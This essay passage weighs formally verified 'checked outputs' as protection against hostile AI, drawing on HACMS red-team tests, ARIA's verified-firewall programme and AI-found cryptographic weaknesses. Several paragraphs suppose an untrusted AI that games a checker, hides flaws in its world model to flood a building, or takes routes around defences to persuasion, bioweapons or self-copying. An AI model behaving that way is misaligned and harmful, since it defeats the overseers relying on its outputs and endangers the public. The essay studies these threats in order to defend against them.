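The objection also applies to verified software, but less strongly. The xv6 project uncovered 11 bugs in the operating system, some of which could crash it, and an AI that finds bugs for a defender can find them for an attacker. But a defender can fix the bugs and prove that the new version is free of them, which nobody can do with human cells. That proof holds against any attacker, whatever AI they use, as long as the attack falls within what the theorem covers.

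One reply is to confine the generator. An AI that knows how to design a virus can't release one if it has no network connection and the checker controls all its outputs. This makes sense for a developer who has the only copy of the AI. Confinement is harder to combine with modelling, because an AI that studies biology needs data and will request experiments. Those requests are outputs too, and somebody has to decide whether they are safe before there is a reliable model to check them against.

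Another reply is to start with narrow systems whose rules people already know. People could describe a RISC-V processor without a dangerous AI, and engineers can write down much of what matters about a water tank. This avoids the circularity, and ARIA has taken roughly this route. But the guarantees cover software and simple machines first, and may never extend to biology.

A more ambitious reply is to have weaker AIs build models for stronger ones. Engineers and an older AI they have good reason to trust could write the world model, and a newer, untrusted AI would only search for outputs and proofs. For the tank, the older AI might read the storm records and set the limit on inflow at 12 units a minute. The newer AI would have to design a drain that could handle that inflow, and could not change the limit. Dalrymple's original gatekeeper plan divided the work in a similar way.

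Having the weaker team write the model could work if all its mistakes were on the cautious side. If the team overestimates the inflow, the operators pay for an unnecessarily large drain. If it overlooks a second pipe, the stronger AI may notice and design a controller that passes the check and floods the building. Uneven progress in proving and modelling makes this worse, because an AI that is excellent at finding plans would be working with a model written by an AI that is much less good at describing the world. The operators could ask the stronger AI to point out mistakes in the model and test whatever it reported, but a hostile AI would not report the mistakes it wanted to exploit.

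The weaker AI also has to be trustworthy, so this reply brings back some of the problem that checked outputs were meant to avoid. Ammann's thesis leaves open whether the leading AI models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

Even if these replies are right, other people could still run a capable AI without a checker. ARIA's programme originally aimed to help build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. By May 2026, Ammann thought timely international agreement was less likely, and the programme had shifted to making society more resilient.

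## What checked outputs have achieved and whether they could be decisive

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Bob asks how confirming the Riemann hypothesis with Alice's provability oracle would save the world. The hypothesis has had a machine-checked proof since November 2026, which gives us some evidence for answering his question.

### What the Riemann proof changed

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis changed a good deal within mathematics. Mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that assumed the hypothesis, and those results now hold unconditionally (Yates 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). Yates doubts that the proof will change many people's lives, but adds that nobody can foresee all the uses of a deep result.

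Cryptography seemed the most likely exception, because RSA, a common encryption method, relies on large prime numbers. But Sophie Schmieg writes in Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026) that the proof means "nothing at all" for cryptography. To make an RSA key, a computer tries random large numbers until it finds primes. The prime number theorem, proved in 1896, already gives the expected number of tries. Among numbers of about 300 digits, roughly one in 700 is prime. The Riemann hypothesis makes such estimates more precise, but that doesn't help anyone factor a particular number.

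Even if a code-breaking method depended on the hypothesis, an attacker wouldn't have needed a proof to use it. They could have run it years ago and checked the factors it produced by multiplying them.

Mathematicians also don't yet understand the proof. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) reports Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to be something people can share, follow and learn from. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) also calls understanding the goal, but expects mathematicians to reach it together and looks forward to that.

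This complaint matters less for safety, since a tank's owner needs to know that it won't overflow but doesn't need a deep insight into why. It does point to a drawback of Alice's oracle, which destroys the proof and reports only one bit. That bit would have confirmed the hundreds of conditional results without giving anyone new ideas to study. The Lean and Mathlib communities have the whole proof and expect mathematicians to explain what is new in it.

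Bob was right that this theorem makes nobody safer from a hostile AI, but Alice's question was a poor choice of example. A theorem about a program that runs a power station could protect people directly, so verified software is the strongest practical candidate for a checked output that matters.

### Verified software under attack

The best evidence predates today's AI. In the 2010s DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017, *The HACMS program*). Its researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. A Red Team of professional hackers who had the source code and all the design documents then tried to break in. The programme assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

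The Red Team began with the original vehicles. While the quadcopter was flying, they told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the team compromised the helicopter's software within an hour.

The researchers then replaced the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of new code and proved three main properties:

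- The software never uses memory in the unsafe ways that many attacks rely on.
- It discards every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
- Every valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually takes effect at the motor controller.

The Red Team had six weeks to break in by radio and failed.

The second test was harder. Manufacturers can rarely replace all their software, so the researchers left a camera program running on unverified Linux. Beneath it they installed seL4, an operating-system core of about 10,000 lines with a proof that it keeps programs in separate compartments. They gave the Red Team full administrator rights inside the Linux compartment, as if a break-in had already succeeded. After another six weeks the Red Team had not broken out of it. In one test they attacked from that compartment in mid-flight and destroyed the camera program, but the quadcopter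 kept flying normally. The helicopter ran similar software, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

By the end of the programme, the Red Team had found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures in the verified components it assessed. This is impressive, since the attackers knew the design and started from inside. But they were people with a few weeks for each test, and an AI could search for much longer and try far more attacks.

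The researchers also limited what counted as an attack. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorized user may give any order, including one that crashes the aircraft, and that nobody can prevent radio jamming. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) adds that HACMS did not consider commands that look harmless but make a drone fail.

Such methods stayed rare because they took so much work. Fisher and colleagues report that designing and writing seL4 took two person-years, proving it correct took another 11, and improving the proof tools took nine more. The proof ran to some 480,000 lines. DARPA reports that parts of the US government and industry have adopted the HACMS tools, and that the Air Force plans to bring formal methods into its Reaper drone programme. AI can now do much of the proving, as the xv6 proof showed.

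### Removing a whole class of flaws

Cofer and colleagues describe the usual approach to security as "patch and pray". For example, a program may set aside 16 bytes of memory for a user's name without checking the input's length. If an attacker sends 40 bytes, the extra 24 overwrite whatever is stored next, which a skilled attacker can use to take control. A patch adds the missing check in that one place, whereas a proof of memory safety covers every write to memory and every message the program could receive.

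The difference matters because an attacker needs only one flaw. If a program has 50 flaws and the defender has a 95% chance of finding each, the chance of finding all 50 is about 8%. With a proof, the defender doesn't need to know how many flaws there were.

Fisher and colleagues describe a project that tested C compilers on randomly generated programs and had found 325 bugs by 2011. One of the compilers was CompCert, which has a proof of correctness. The testers found bugs in its unverified front end and in its model of the hardware, but none in its verified middle section after about six years of processor time. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in the corresponding section.

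AI has made patching look less adequate. ARIA's 2026 call for cybersecurity proposals notes that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Defenders can use such discoveries too, but each computer stays open to attack until they patch it. In August 2026 more than 100 companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water treatment plants and other infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

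### The firewall and the funding call

In an interview with ARIA in November 2025, Dalrymple said the leading idea for demonstrating the programme's tools was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent signals over dedicated wires. Many of these connections now use the internet, where attackers can reach them. The firewall would secure the connection between two points in such a system.

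At a waterworks, the theorem might be that only messages with valid credentials from the control room can reach the pumps, much like the quadcopter's second property. Operators could keep the old pumps and their software, which matters because they can rarely shut down a waterworks to rebuild it.

By May 2026 the idea had grown into a £20 million funding call with a wider list of targets, including the software that decides which devices may join a private network, the SSH programs administrators use to log in to servers, and proof checkers themselves. ARIA planned to fund three to six teams to build and verify such components, and one independent team to attack them. It expects both sides to use AI. The work runs in eight-week cycles until November 2027. In each cycle, the builders have six weeks, the attackers have one week to break the result, and everyone spends the last week reviewing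 what happened and choosing the next target.

ARIA argues that defenders have the natural advantage against attacks that consist only of sending data to a machine, which it calls pure cyber. If a proof confines the machine to its intended behaviour, ARIA says, "there is nothing left for the attacker to find". This holds only as far as the specification and the trusted base are right, so ARIA is also funding attackers.

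ARIA's definition of pure cyber also excludes tricked employees, misconfigured systems, tampering by suppliers and physical leaks. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, so complete success would still leave most of the cost. It nevertheless values a robust solution at a trillion pounds a year or more. The figure is rough because it extrapolates from an estimate for 2020, but even a small fraction of it would justify spending £20 million.

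### From gatekeepers to resilience

Ammann's 2026 thesis records doubts that international agreement would come in time, and these were one reason ARIA turned from gatekeepers to resilience. Another reason, given on ARIA's programme page, is that the original plan relied on the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available", which ARIA now considers false. If anyone can obtain an AI that designs attacks, a gatekeeper around one company's AI doesn't stop attacks designed by other AIs.

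Under the new aim, the same kind of proof protects different people. A gatekeeper restricts the AI behind it and works only if the AI's operator agrees to use it. A verified firewall protects a waterworks from every AI, including those whose operators would never accept a gatekeeper. This partly answers the worry that other people can run a capable AI without a checker. But the firewall's protection is much narrower, because it covers one connection, whereas the gatekeeper was meant to cover everything a deployed AI did.

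### Whether many useful outputs could add up

Many verified components might make the world much harder for any AI to attack, though no firewall could be the pivotal act Bob wanted.

One argument that checked outputs could be decisive is that software is easy to copy. ARIA points out that a single bug in an SSH program can give attackers control of millions of machines. A verified replacement would need to be proved only once to protect them all. HACMS showed that a small verified core can protect a vehicle full of unverified code, so people don't have to verify everything. They could start with operating-system cores, compilers, browsers and cryptographic software, on which nearly everything else depends. An AI that couldn't break into computers would find it harder to steal money, seize machinery or copy itself. Better security could also stop thieves from taking the trained weights of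 a powerful AI, so fewer people would have access to it. Ammann expects the most important uses of ARIA's tools to come from other people after the programme ends.

Verified outputs might also make agreements easier to enforce. The thesis describes work on ways for one organization to rely on another's proof without seeing confidential details. Rival developers could perhaps use this to show they were respecting a limit on AI development, but they would have to agree on the limit first.

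The argument against verified software being decisive is that it doesn't stop anyone from training a hostile superintelligence, which wouldn't have to attack computers. It could persuade or pay people, or design a biological virus. If verified software closed four of ten routes to catastrophe, an attacker who picked a route at random would fail 40% of the time, but one who looked for an open route would always find one. Companies also have to install the verified components, which they may put off for years.

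The sceptics have the better argument if the goal is to stop a superintelligence, because it would look for the routes that were still open. The case for accumulation is stronger against criminals and weaker AIs, which can't switch routes so easily. Closing the routes they use most would prevent a lot of harm and could give people more time to work on the problem of superintelligence.

### Correct answers that do harm

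More checked outputs don't always make people safer, because a checker tests only whether an answer is correct, not whether anyone should have it. The same check that accepts the harmless factors of 8051 would accept the factors of a 617-digit number that could let a thief work out a bank's secret RSA key.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that Claude Mythos Preview had found. One roughly halved the bits of security of HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. A method meant to take 2^128 steps to break would then take about 2^64. The other was a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the standard cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

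*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the two attacks differ greatly in how easy they are to check. The HAWK attack breaks a weakened version of HAWK in a few hours, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. The AES attack needs 2^89 operations, far too many to run, so experts have to check the reasoning instead. A Lean proof could help, but they would still have to check its statement. The easiest attacks to verify are therefore often the most practical, which can also do the most damage.

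The next discoveries were more serious. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and urged everyone to move to the newer post-quantum standards, which the findings don't affect.

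No proof checker could have decided to withhold the methods. A specification could in principle require that an output not help attackers, but proving this would take a model of who might read the output and what they could do with it. Reducing the output to one bit wouldn't always help, because if an oracle confirmed that a fast attack on a particular cipher exists, attackers would know which cipher to work on.

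Keeping such findings secret also has a drawback, since defenders need some warning to replace weak cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI cite an argument by Shafi Goldwasser, one of the inventors of interactive proofs, that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Discoveries like these can also undermine verified defences. Suppose the waterworks' firewall has a proof that it passes only messages with a valid digital signature. If somebody learns to forge signatures, the proof still holds, but the firewall will pass forged messages to the pumps.

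### What would settle the dispute

A convincing demonstration would be a formally specified defence that holds against the strongest attacking AI. For example, engineers could verify all the software that connects a waterworks to the internet. Attackers would then have months to break in, using the source code, the specification, the proofs and the best available models, including unreleased ones.

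The attackers should be free to try anything, including attacks the theorem doesn't cover. If they did something the theorem rules out, the checker or another part of the trusted base would be at fault. If they kept getting in through routes the theorem doesn't cover, that would support the sceptics who think proofs mostly move the problem elsewhere. If they failed at many different installations, that would be good reason to think checked outputs can protect things people depend on, even from an AI more capable than the defenders.

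Even that result wouldn't meet Bob's standard. To meet it, somebody would have to find a statement whose proof would let people prevent a hostile superintelligence anywhere in the world. The statement might describe a powerful AI that is safe to build, but nobody has yet written such a description in a formal language, so a generator has no such statement to prove.
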